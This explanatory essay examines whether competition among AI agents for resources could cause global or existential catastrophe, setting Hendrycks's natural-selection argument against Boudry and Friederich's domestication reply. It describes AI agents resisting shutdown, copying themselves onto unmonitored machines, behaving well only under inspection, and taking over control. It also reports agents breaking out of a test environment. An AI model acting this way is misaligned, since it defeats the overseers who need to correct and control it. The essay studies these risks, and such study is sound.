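# Competition among AI agents for resources as a route to global catastrophe

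## What AI agents compete for, and what counts as a global or an existential catastrophe

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools, accounts or machines. For example, a program told by its owner to raise a shop's sales might spend weeks rewriting the website, buying advertising and negotiating with suppliers, which makes it an agent in a way that a chatbot answering a single question is not. Researchers who study AI risk have asked what would happen if such agents became very capable and very numerous, since they would depend on many of the same resources as each other and as people.

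AI agents compete for computing power, energy, money, materials, land, data and human attention. An agent is a running program, so it needs processors, which in turn need electricity, buildings and metals. Money buys all of these, as well as human labour. Attention matters to any agent whose goal depends on customers or voters. When one agent uses most of these resources, less is left for others. For example, a processor running one agent's calculations cannot run another's at the same time. Data is the main exception, since many agents can hold copies of the same file.

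### Why agents with different goals need the same things

Two agents with unrelated goals may still have reason to compete. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals will tend to pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same few means help achieve almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already listed such means in 2008, including staying in operation, gaining resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goal unchanged.

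Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that a machine built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. More processors raise the chance of finding a proof, and getting them takes money, energy and land. The machine also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because that would prevent the proof. It doesn't need to like money or fear death to have these reasons. An agent built to sell shoes would have the same reasons to acquire resources, so the two agents may bid for the same data centre even though their goals don't conflict.

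The tendency to acquire resources is strongest when the goal is open-ended. An agent that has to book one train ticket needs little and stops once the ticket is booked. Omohundro described his list as tendencies that will appear unless someone specifically counteracts them. An agent may also trade for what it needs, and a purely self-interested agent would do so whenever the losses or risks of seizing it outweighed the gains. This gives agents of similar strength a reason to deal peacefully with each other, but it does not protect people who hold something that a far stronger agent needs.

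The standard objection is that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent being likely to pursue it. Gallow, a philosopher, used decision theory to ask what an agent would choose if its desires were set by chance alone. He concluded that we should not think it more likely than not that the agent would make choices that promote its own survival or help it acquire resources, and that most of the means on Bostrom's list are not convergent even in this weak sense. Critics replied that his models leave out the actions in dispute, which are those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later.

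Gallow's argument somewhat weakens claims about all possible minds. It applies less to the agents that companies build, because nobody picks their goals at random. A firm that tells an agent to maximise profit is directly asking it to acquire resources. There is also a little evidence from an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it, said in September 2026 that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to the group. But this is only one incident, and the agents were cooperating.

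### Three contests

In news reports, "AI race" usually means a contest between the companies and states that build AI systems. They compete for customers, investment, skilled staff, chips and military advantage. People make the decisions in this contest, and AI systems are what they are trying to produce.

A different kind of competition begins once owners with conflicting interests put agents to work. Two banks may each deploy an agent to trade against the other, or two armies may each deploy agents to break into the other's networks. The agents compete faster than any human can follow, but each acts on its owner's behalf. If the owners settled their conflict, they could in principle stop their agents.

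Agents could also compete for themselves, securing their own continued operation and resources at others' expense without an owner asking them to. "Selfish" describes this behaviour, whatever the agent feels, if anything. Such an agent might rent servers with money it has earned, copy itself to unmonitored machines, or bargain with other agents for protection.

The developers' contest can produce the other two. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to release an agent before it has finished testing it, and to sell it to anyone who will pay, including firms that compete with each other. Because an agent that waits for human approval reacts more slowly than one that does not, each buyer has a reason to loosen its agent's limits as long as its competitors do the same. An agent can then come to act for itself in several ways. Its training may have given it a goal that its developer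 never intended, which hurried testing is less likely to catch. Its owner may go bankrupt or lose interest while the agent still has access to an account with money in it. Developers also tend to copy whichever versions win, and over many rounds that could favour agents that look after themselves.

Competition among agents also speeds up the race among developers, since a government that sees a rival's agents gaining ground will press its own developers to hurry. But the two problems need different remedies. An agreement between companies could slow the developers' race, but it would not affect agents that already run without an owner. People would have to find those agents and shut them down, cut them off from resources or bargain with them.

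### One dominant power or several

All three contests require a multipolar world, in which several agents or groups hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) calls the opposite condition a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territorial division. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart. It may contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

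Much of the literature on AI risk concerns a single system that outgrows all opposition. Competition poses a different danger because it can lead to an outcome that no participant intends or welcomes. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that may be insoluble among many independent powers, such as arms races, a scramble for space that uses up resources everyone might have shared, and evolutionary pressures with terrible results. He also recognises the risk of a bad singleton. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and their example can inspire reform, but these remedies are missing under a singleton because it has no neighbours.

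A multipolar world can also become a singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he adds that surveillance and other security technology might make one permanently stable. If he is right, a multipolar world of competing agents would be temporary, and the competition may determine who or what ends up in charge.

### Two scales of catastrophe

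A global catastrophe is serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) acknowledge that the term has no sharp definition, but they give two reference points. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or causes 10 trillion dollars of damage, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed, but not one that kills 10,000 people or causes 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately leave the thousandfold range in between vague. By this measure, global catastrophes have happened many times, and humanity as a whole has recovered from each. Their partial list includes the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

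An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives a shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and expressly excludes new dark ages, however terrible, from which humanity could emerge. Ord sorts the possible outcomes by what becomes locked in: a world without people, a world where civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, or a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a form with little or no value.

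Permanence is the most important element of these definitions, and Bostrom quotes a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows why. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposes that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit himself held that the difference between the two wars is much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be 10^16 more lives. By contrast, the world wars, the Holocaust and the 1918 influenza hardly show on a graph of world population over the past century.

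That arithmetic depends on counting a possible future life as heavily as a present one, which many people reject. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that the weight given to possible future people greatly affects how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser global one. The classification itself does not depend on that weight, so people can agree that a loss is permanent and still disagree about how bad it is.

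A harder question is when the catastrophe takes place. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and rules for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a volcanic eruption kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but they place most of the damage at the moment the regime became inescapable. They then suppose that a slight chance of escape remains. If an existential catastrophe has to be a permanent loss, it is now unclear whether the takeover counts, and it would be odd to say that it did if people later broke free. They therefore propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary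 Greaves (2023) also says it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and she surveys definitions that might be useful.

By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originated on Earth, not only the biological species. Read literally, that could include AI agents, so replacing people with machines might leave humanity's potential intact if the machines had the qualities that people have reason to value. He warns that a successor species might lack those qualities, and that intelligence alone is not enough. The definition at the start of this discussion is stricter because it counts human extinction as an existential catastrophe whatever comes after.

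### Three invented cases

Suppose first that agents trading electricity for rival owners cause power grids to fail across several continents, and engineers need a week to restore supply. Hospitals lose patients and cities run short of clean water. The world economy produces just over 100 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services a year, so even a complete worldwide halt for a week would cost only about 2 trillion. The event would probably fall in the vague range between Bostrom and Cirkovic's markers. It would become a clear global catastrophe if deaths reached 10 million or if the after-effects multiplied the cost fivefold. It would not be an existential catastrophe, because the power comes back. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) calls such harm "endurable", meaning that people can recover from it or find ways to cope.

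A war that killed a tenth of humanity would claim more than 800 million lives, some eighty times the upper marker. It would be among the worst events in history but, taken alone, would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Ord's essay *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*, republished by the website CuencaHighLife, gives a rough precedent. Ord estimates that disease, war and occupation in the Americas after Europeans arrived may have killed as many as 10% of the world's people, and judges that even this did not threaten humanity's long-term potential. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because those deaths fell mainly on one part of the world over about a century, whereas a modern war could kill people everywhere within weeks and wreck the industry on which the survivors depend.

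In the last case, nobody dies, but agents gradually take over running banks, factories, power stations and armed forces. By the time people try to regain control, no vote, strike or order has any effect. The economy may even be growing. The event would not show up in counts of deaths or financial losses, but it could still be an existential catastrophe. It would then also count as a global catastrophe, since Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks.

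Whether losing control to AI agents is an existential catastrophe depends on what the agents do next. If they went on using the world's resources in ways that people would endorse, much of the value of the future might survive. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the test is how probable that was when control passed. There are grounds for pessimism, because agents under pressure from rivals may have few resources to spare for anyone else's welfare, and people could no longer correct the arrangement if it went wrong.

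The outage and the war also matter on the existential scale because they could cause such a loss. Bostrom and Cirkovic observe that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order. After a week without power, governments might hand the grid to agents that react faster than human operators, and then find that they cannot run it without the agents. In a war, each side has a reason to give its agents command of weapons and supply, because the side that hesitates may lose. Catastrophes have led states to concentrate authority before. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and he expects that another catastrophe could speed the formation of a singleton, which need not answer to people.

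A war might also leave survivors who never rebuild. Bostrom points out that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why people would not recover, since one might expect them to rebuild eventually even after a global nuclear war. Competing agents could prevent that recovery. Survivors of earlier disasters could still use the land, mines and rivers. If agents outlasted the war and kept the power stations and factories for their own purposes, survivors would have to compete with a stronger rival for the resources they needed to rebuild.

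## The argument from natural selection, and the reply from domestication

According to instrumental convergence, an agent seeks resources because they would help it achieve its goal. Natural selection offers another explanation, which depends less on the agent's goal than on which agents survive and spread. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, has made the main case for this explanation.

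Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition will weaken the measures people take to keep agents safe. This could happen even if nobody designs agents to be selfish and many developers are careful. If a few developers build agents that care less about people, and those agents win more customers, the careful developers' agents will become rare.

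By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, such as its code or its learned habits, often at others' expense. His first example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does this without malice or understanding. In the same sense, he often counts an AI system as selfish when it takes over a task and leaves people without work, even if the system doesn't know what a human is. He also counts an agent that treats other AI systems generously and people badly, and one that helps people build more capable successors that happen to be harder to understand. Hendrycks and his co-authors repeated this last example in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The definition is so broad that it covers some behaviour that customers would happily pay for.

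### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others because of their traits (differential fitness). Any population that meets all three conditions will evolve. None of them requires genes, so they can apply to web browsers as well as finches.

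Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because their users want different things from them. A bank, an army and a family will each adapt a general model to their own needs. A mixed population is also less likely to fail all at once from a single flaw.

AI agents easily meet the condition of heredity because developers can copy an agent exactly or modify an existing one. Even when developers train a new model from scratch, they reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Agents can also imitate each other. Hendrycks points out that the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait's frequency changes over time, requires only that successive versions resemble each other, not that anything reproduces.

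Differential fitness follows from the market. Customers adopt some agents and abandon others, and companies with weaker products imitate the stronger ones.

These conditions are easy to meet, and Hendrycks says languages, musical genres and car designs also meet them. He thinks AI agents are more dangerous because they can act on their own, compete with people directly and perhaps eventually exist without them. In the slides for a lecture with the same title, he calls the risk a question of degree. Selection will be intense if agents adapt quickly, come in many different kinds and have owners who compete hard. The number of generations matters more than the number of years, and while a human generation takes decades, Hendrycks imagines agents that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

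### Why selection might favour selfish agents

An agent with weak restraints has more options than one with strong restraints. Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The two behave alike most of the time, but the second does better when a crime would be profitable and go undetected. Its owner sees only the better results, and competitors copy the agent.

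Selection can also favor agents that are hard to shut down. Suppose a firm runs two agents. It can easily switch off one, but switching off the other would halt the business because payroll and deliveries depend on it. When the firm cuts costs, it will probably drop the first and keep the second, even if the second never planned to survive. Selection may likewise favor agents that merely seem useful, and agents that gather money and influence, because money and influence help them do what their owners ask.

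Competition also gives owners a reason to loosen their agents' limits, and Hendrycks expects them to do so in stages. They would check an agent's work carefully at first, then stop as months passed without a mistake. They would give it vaguer tasks, then access to bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire.

He compares three generations of software as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, twenty years later, learned chess by playing against itself, and nobody could read its strategy off its code. Large language models later showed abilities that their developers had not foreseen. This history supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish. AlphaZero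 is much harder to understand than Deep Blue, but neither program does anything to stop people from switching it off.

### Why kinship and reciprocity may not protect people

Natural selection has also produced much cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and worker ants spend their lives serving a colony without having offspring. Hendrycks considers whether each mechanism that biologists use to explain such behaviour would lead AI agents to treat people well.

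Reciprocity is help given in the expectation of a return, either from the individual who received it or from others who hear of it. Hendrycks accepts that it might work between people and agents of about equal ability. He doubts that it would last once agents were far more capable, because people would have little to offer them. People seldom cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer people. The agents could still gain by cooperating with one another, which would leave people out.

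This argument may underrate what people could offer, since bargaining power depends on what a party controls as well as its abilities. The owners of power stations and data centres have something to trade with much more capable agents, as long as courts and police can enforce their ownership. Reciprocity would then fail when people lost that control, possibly long after agents had become more capable than them.

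Kin selection offers people less. By a rule named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours a costly act of help when

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper.

Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. An AI agent inherits no genes from people, so its relatedness to them is close to zero, and no realistic benefit to a person is large enough for selection to favour helping. Two copies of the same agent have a relatedness close to one, so selection would favour almost any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Kin selection could therefore make agents loyal to their own copies and indifferent to people. Hendrycks remarks that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that we would not want AI systems to treat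 us as we treat cows.

Selection can also act on whole groups, because a group whose members make sacrifices for each other may defeat a group whose members don't. But this would protect people only if groups of people and agents outperformed groups of agents alone. Group selection can also make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop and vicious towards others.

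Hendrycks also considers whether more intelligent agents would simply be more moral. He replies that this would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for people, and agents act on them. He does not rule any of this out, but he would not stake humanity's future on all of it being true.

### A worked example

These numbers are invented, only to show how a small advantage builds up. Suppose 1% of a large population of agents have a selfish trait, such as a habit of making themselves hard to replace. In every copying cycle, the selfish agents leave 5% more copies than the ordinary ones.

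It is easiest to follow the ratio of selfish agents to ordinary agents, which starts at 1 to 99. Each cycle multiplies it by 1.05, so after *n* cycles

ratio = (1/99) × 1.05^*n*.

The variant makes up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which happens when 1.05^*n* = 99. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

*n* = ln 99 / ln 1.05 = 4.595 / 0.0488 ≈ 94 cycles.

The early growth would be easy to miss. One cycle raises the variant's share from 1% to about 1.05%, and after 47 cycles the share is still about 9%. Another 47 cycles raise it to half, and 94 more raise it to 99%. The variant reaches half the population in about three months if a cycle lasts one day, but in 47 years if a cycle is a product release every six months.

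Now suppose that people find and remove a fraction *r* of the selfish agents in each cycle. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − *r*) each time, and it shrinks if this number is less than 1:

1.05 × (1 − *r*) < 1, so *r* > 1 − 1/1.05 ≈ 0.048.

If people remove more than about 4.8% of the selfish agents per cycle, the variant dies out. At 6% the multiplier is 0.987, and the ratio halves about every 53 cycles. At 4% the multiplier is 1.008, so the variant still takes over, but it needs about 577 cycles to reach half the population, compared with 94 when no agents are removed.

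Unreliable inheritance has much the same effect as removal. If more than 4.8% of a selfish agent's copies lost the trait, a rare selfish variant could not spread.

The example leaves out several complications. In a small population, chance may eliminate a rare variant even if it has an advantage. New selfish variants may also keep appearing, so removal would keep them rare without eliminating them. But the example includes the two quantities that matter most, the selfish agents' copying advantage and the rate at which people remove them. Hendrycks argues that the advantage will be positive and the removal rate too low, but his critics doubt both claims.

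### Cowen's request for a model

Hendrycks's paper contains no calculation of this kind. The economist Tyler Cowen criticized this omission in April 2023 in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics both have many formal models, and asked why Hendrycks had not used one before reaching such an extreme conclusion. He understood Hendrycks to put the probability of doom above 80%, and asked how well tested a model should be before a prominent researcher announces such a figure.

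Cowen wanted any model to include two simple ideas. People copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor. Most people also don't try to hire ruthless employees or research assistants, so they may not choose ruthless agents either. In the worked example, the selfish variant's 5% advantage might instead be a 5% disadvantage. The ratio would be multiplied by 0.95 in each cycle, and the selfish variant would disappear even without inspectors.

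His other idea was that people could use principal-agent contracts, which economists study as a way to pay someone whose effort cannot be fully observed. In the standard theory, an agent that is indifferent to risk will work as hard as if the employer could observe all its effort, provided it bears the gains and losses from its own work. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. If AI agents shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, and selection would again work against them.

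Cowen limits both ideas to the early period of AI development. A contract also works only if somebody can enforce it and the agent wants the payment or fears losing it. Cowen's point about pleasing customers is harder to dismiss, although Hendrycks has a partial answer. Customers reward whatever seems useful, and when they are misinformed, an agent that tells them what they expect to hear may please them more than an honest one.

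### Darwinian spaces and domesticated animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made a more thorough reply in *The Selfish Machine?*, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this tells us much about what kind of agents will result.

They draw on Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places each evolving population in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely the population resembles the standard cases in biology. These dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in a trait produce small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Animals evolving in the wild score highly on most of these. Empires are a marginal case,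 since successful ones grow at their neighbours' expense but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because they copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich find several differences between AI development and the standard cases. Animals inherit traits from one or two parents, but AI companies borrow ideas from all their competitors at once, especially when some publish their models openly. This makes it harder to say which lineage is being selected. AI systems may also change in large leaps, or engineers may redesign them from scratch, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. In the worked example, these differences would matter if they broke the link between a selfish agent and its successors. But borrowing could also help a selfish trait spread if competitors copied it along with the feature they wanted.

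Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be whether selection is blind or directed. No one chooses which finches survive in the wild, but a plant breeder chooses which seeds to sow with a purpose in mind. Engineers direct AI development by deciding which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think choosing what to keep matters more, because even if the changes were completely random, people could still keep only the agents that behaved as they wanted.

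Domestication is evolution in which people decide which variants reproduce, and it produced most dogs. Breeders have favoured meekness and obedience for many generations, and people often kill dogs that attack them or prevent those dogs from breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet selection has made many breeds the opposite of selfish.

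Boudry and Friederich say that a domesticated system is not necessarily a safe one. Breeders selected certain fighting dogs for viciousness towards other animals, or towards anyone but the owner. Boudry and Friederich compare this to an army breeding AI systems for lethality, which they would count as domesticated however dangerous the systems were.

Their reply therefore applies mainly to agents that compete on their own behalf. It offers little reassurance about agents that compete on behalf of rival owners, because an owner may want an agent that is obedient to them and ruthless towards everyone else.

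*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a summary for general readers, extends the comparison. Dog breeders had to start with wolves, and thousands of years of breeding have not removed every wolf trait from dogs. Sheep and pigs still struggle when they are in danger. AI systems have no wild ancestors, so Boudry thinks their designers could aim for machines with no self-preservation at all. But language models learn from text written by people, who are products of natural selection, so the models may not start out entirely free of its influence.

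### Two meanings of natural selection

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". To argue that AI systems will undergo it, he uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers dog breeding as well as evolution in the wild. To argue that it produces selfishness, he cites lions, cuckoos and parasites, which evolved without a breeder. Each premise is plausible under one of these meanings, but the conclusion follows only if both premises use the same one. Dogs are a counterexample to the selfishness premise under the minimal definition. If "natural selection" instead covers only blind selection, without a breeder, Hendrycks would have to show that selection among AI systems is blind, and meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't show that.

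They make a related point about the word "selfish". Biologists sometimes call genes selfish because genes persist by getting themselves copied. One could similarly say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears. The description isn't false, but it adds nothing, since the breeder's taste already explains the ears, and it doesn't make the spaniel dangerous. Hendrycks's definition, which is based on the spread of information, makes it similarly easy to slip from harmless cases to alarming ones.

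Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He explains that he ignores the distinction between artificial and natural selection because competition constrains the people who do the selecting. A company that selects agents for friendliness at the expense of performance may lose customers to a company that doesn't. He argues that most choices in AI development reflect what companies need to stay competitive rather than what would be safest. He adds that it may be too late to select against a trait once agents are widely used and people depend on them.

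If he is right, the AI companies doing the breeding are themselves under selection, and those that breed for the wrong traits go out of business. But whether they must breed for selfishness depends on what the market rewards. If customers want agents that are reliable and easy to correct, competition pushes companies towards those traits. Boudry and Friederich point to aircraft and nuclear power as industries that became safer while firms competed. Boudry adds that even hostile governments have no use for agents that might turn against their makers.

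But an owner's interests can differ from everyone else's. Customers notice when an agent cheats them, but they may not notice or mind when it cheats a stranger on their behalf. An agent that breaks the law profitably and undetected serves its owner well, so it is hard to answer Hendrycks's example by appealing to customer satisfaction. Boudry and Friederich would have to rely on the other pressures they list, such as regulation, liability and safety testing, which work only if a third party detects the harm.

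They also consider whether people can select sensibly among systems they don't understand. They reply that breeders managed without any knowledge of DNA, although their experiments sometimes went wrong, and some varieties of potato turned out poisonous. Ignorance of the mechanism makes selection less reliable, but it doesn't by itself favour selfishness. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an AI system, unlike a potato, might behave differently when it is being watched.

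### Agents that hide traits

A capable agent might work out how people choose which agents to keep, and then behave well whenever it is being watched. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and allowed higher ones on the road. He also notes that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either. People inclined to either often restrain themselves when they expect to be caught, so punishment doesn't remove the inclination from the population.

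In the worked example, suppose that inspectors remove 6% of openly selfish agents in each cycle but only 1% of those that behave well under inspection. The open variant dies out, but the concealed variant's ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04, each cycle, so it would grow from 1% to half the population in about 119 cycles. Concealment may reduce the variant's advantage, because an agent that behaves well under observation gives up whatever it could have gained by behaving badly. If the advantage fell from 5% to 1%, removing 1% per cycle would be just enough to stop the variant from spreading.

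Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to subvert its domestication. But they say the objection may be circular, because an agent that hides selfish intentions must already have them, and the argument was supposed to explain their origin. They also say a truly Darwinian version would require the deception to continue over many generations of agents, each slightly more selfish and dominant than the last, while designers never responded effectively. They see no compelling reason to expect this. If a single generation of agents deceived its makers and seized power, that might be a catastrophe, but natural selection would not have caused it.

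The charge of circularity only partly succeeds. In biology, mutation produces a new trait, and natural selection then determines whether it becomes common. Hendrycks likewise needs to assume only a few slightly selfish agents at the start, like the 1% in the example. Flawed training or a careless owner's instructions could produce them. So could instrumental convergence, which Boudry and Friederich explicitly exclude from the scope of their paper.

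The first such agents don't have to intend to deceive anyone either. A green tree pit viper looks like a vine without having planned to. Similarly, an agent might have a harmful habit that appears only in situations the testers never tried. It would pass the tests, and companies would copy it along with its habit. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin on this limit of selection by humans: "Man can act only on external and visible characters."

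Their point about gradual change is stronger. Developers can examine many copies of an agent, compare versions and withdraw a whole product line, which gives them more chances to catch a growing problem than a dog breeder has. How often they would catch and remove problem agents is an empirical question, and neither side estimates it.

### Feral agents

A domesticated animal becomes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own. House cats fall in between, because they live with people but mostly choose their own mates. By analogy, a feral AI agent is one that copies itself without human permission or supervision. Boudry and Friederich contrast this with GPT-5, which exists because people decided to develop and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made altered copies of itself.

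Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about feral agents. If agents made varied copies of themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, blind selection could begin to act on them. Boudry and Friederich would expect this selection, over many generations, to produce agents that strive for dominance and aggressively resist people who try to switch them off. They consider this a grave danger to human societies and conclude that people must always control which AI systems are copied and distributed.

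They say such a contest might start because human error releases agents, or because someone sets it up deliberately. In a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, for example, an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by having millions of robots fight inside a walled park for control of a factory, which the winners use to make more robots like themselves.

Boudry and Friederich still doubt that escape from human control would always lead to blind selection. Intelligent agents might plan their own evolution by choosing which features to keep. They see no reason why a superintelligent system would rely on a slow and bumbling process when it could redesign itself. They argue that humans have already used foresight to bring the evolution of livestock, crops and many cultural traditions partly under control, and that greater intelligence would extend this control.

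But an agent can plan its own changes and still face competitors that it does not control. Hendrycks describes what he calls fitness convergence, in which agents that can edit their own values compete. Some edit themselves to value their own spread above everything else. Others keep an interest in beauty, fairness or human welfare and spend resources on it. If competition is intense enough, the first group displaces the second, even though every agent designed itself with great foresight. Selection among them would still be blind in the sense that no one would choose the overall result.

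This outcome depends on intense competition continuing without an agreement to limit it. A single agent that ruled the rest could stop the process, and so could the agents together if they made and enforced a treaty. Agents far ahead of their rivals could also pursue other values for a long time. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that self-directed evolution need not end in selfishness, but that possibility gives people no assurance when several powerful agents are competing.

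The collaboration changed both authors' minds to some extent. Boudry writes that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously. Friederich, who was always the more worried of the two, is now less concerned that evolution will produce selfish AI systems, but he still fears other routes to disaster.

### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, concerns AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. This distinction is close to the one Boudry and Friederich draw between domesticated and feral agents,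 but Müller and his co-authors think current trends may soon move AI from the domesticated category to the feral one.

They also think evolution could be faster among AI systems than in biology. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, AI systems could pass on what they learned during their lifetimes and improve themselves by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Boudry and Friederich argue that deliberate design makes evolution less Darwinian and so less likely to produce selfishness by default, whereas Müller and his colleagues think it speeds up a dangerous process. Both could be true, since design speeds up change in whatever direction the competition rewards. Müller and his colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

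Boudry restated his position in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He welcomed the new paper's attention to evolution, and called it strange that debates about AI risk rely so heavily on instrumental convergence when natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish creatures. He added that escape is worth taking seriously because evolution favours the pests that best survive attempts to destroy them, and after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. But he disagreed with the paper about how near the danger is. He argued that evolution alone doesn't make AI systems selfish, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

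He made the same complaint in a comment to the journal, calling the biologists' view of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered in July by appealing to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle gives a reason to act before the question is settled, but it doesn't show that the danger is near or which measures are cost-effective.

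In a letter published the same month, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators could not apply it as it stands. They propose assessing how far an agent, together with the software around it, has acquired the ability to evolve. Some cases would be hard to classify, as the house cat is. For instance, a company might approve a monthly computing budget and let its agent decide how many copies to run, how to modify them and which to delete. The company could still stop the whole operation, but it would no longer be choosing which variants survived.

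## Mathematical models of races, contests and displacement

Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model. Other researchers have built formal models of competition over AI, and economists and political scientists have older models of contests, bargaining and prices that apply to it. In nearly all of these models, the players are companies, states or households. A model shows which assumptions lead to a bad outcome, so readers can check whether those assumptions hold for AI agents before applying the result.

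### Racing to the precipice

A race model is a mathematical model in which rivals gain speed by giving up safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early and influential one for AI. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI system. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and some maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

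*c* − *s*,

and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down by assumption. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

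Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

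*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*).

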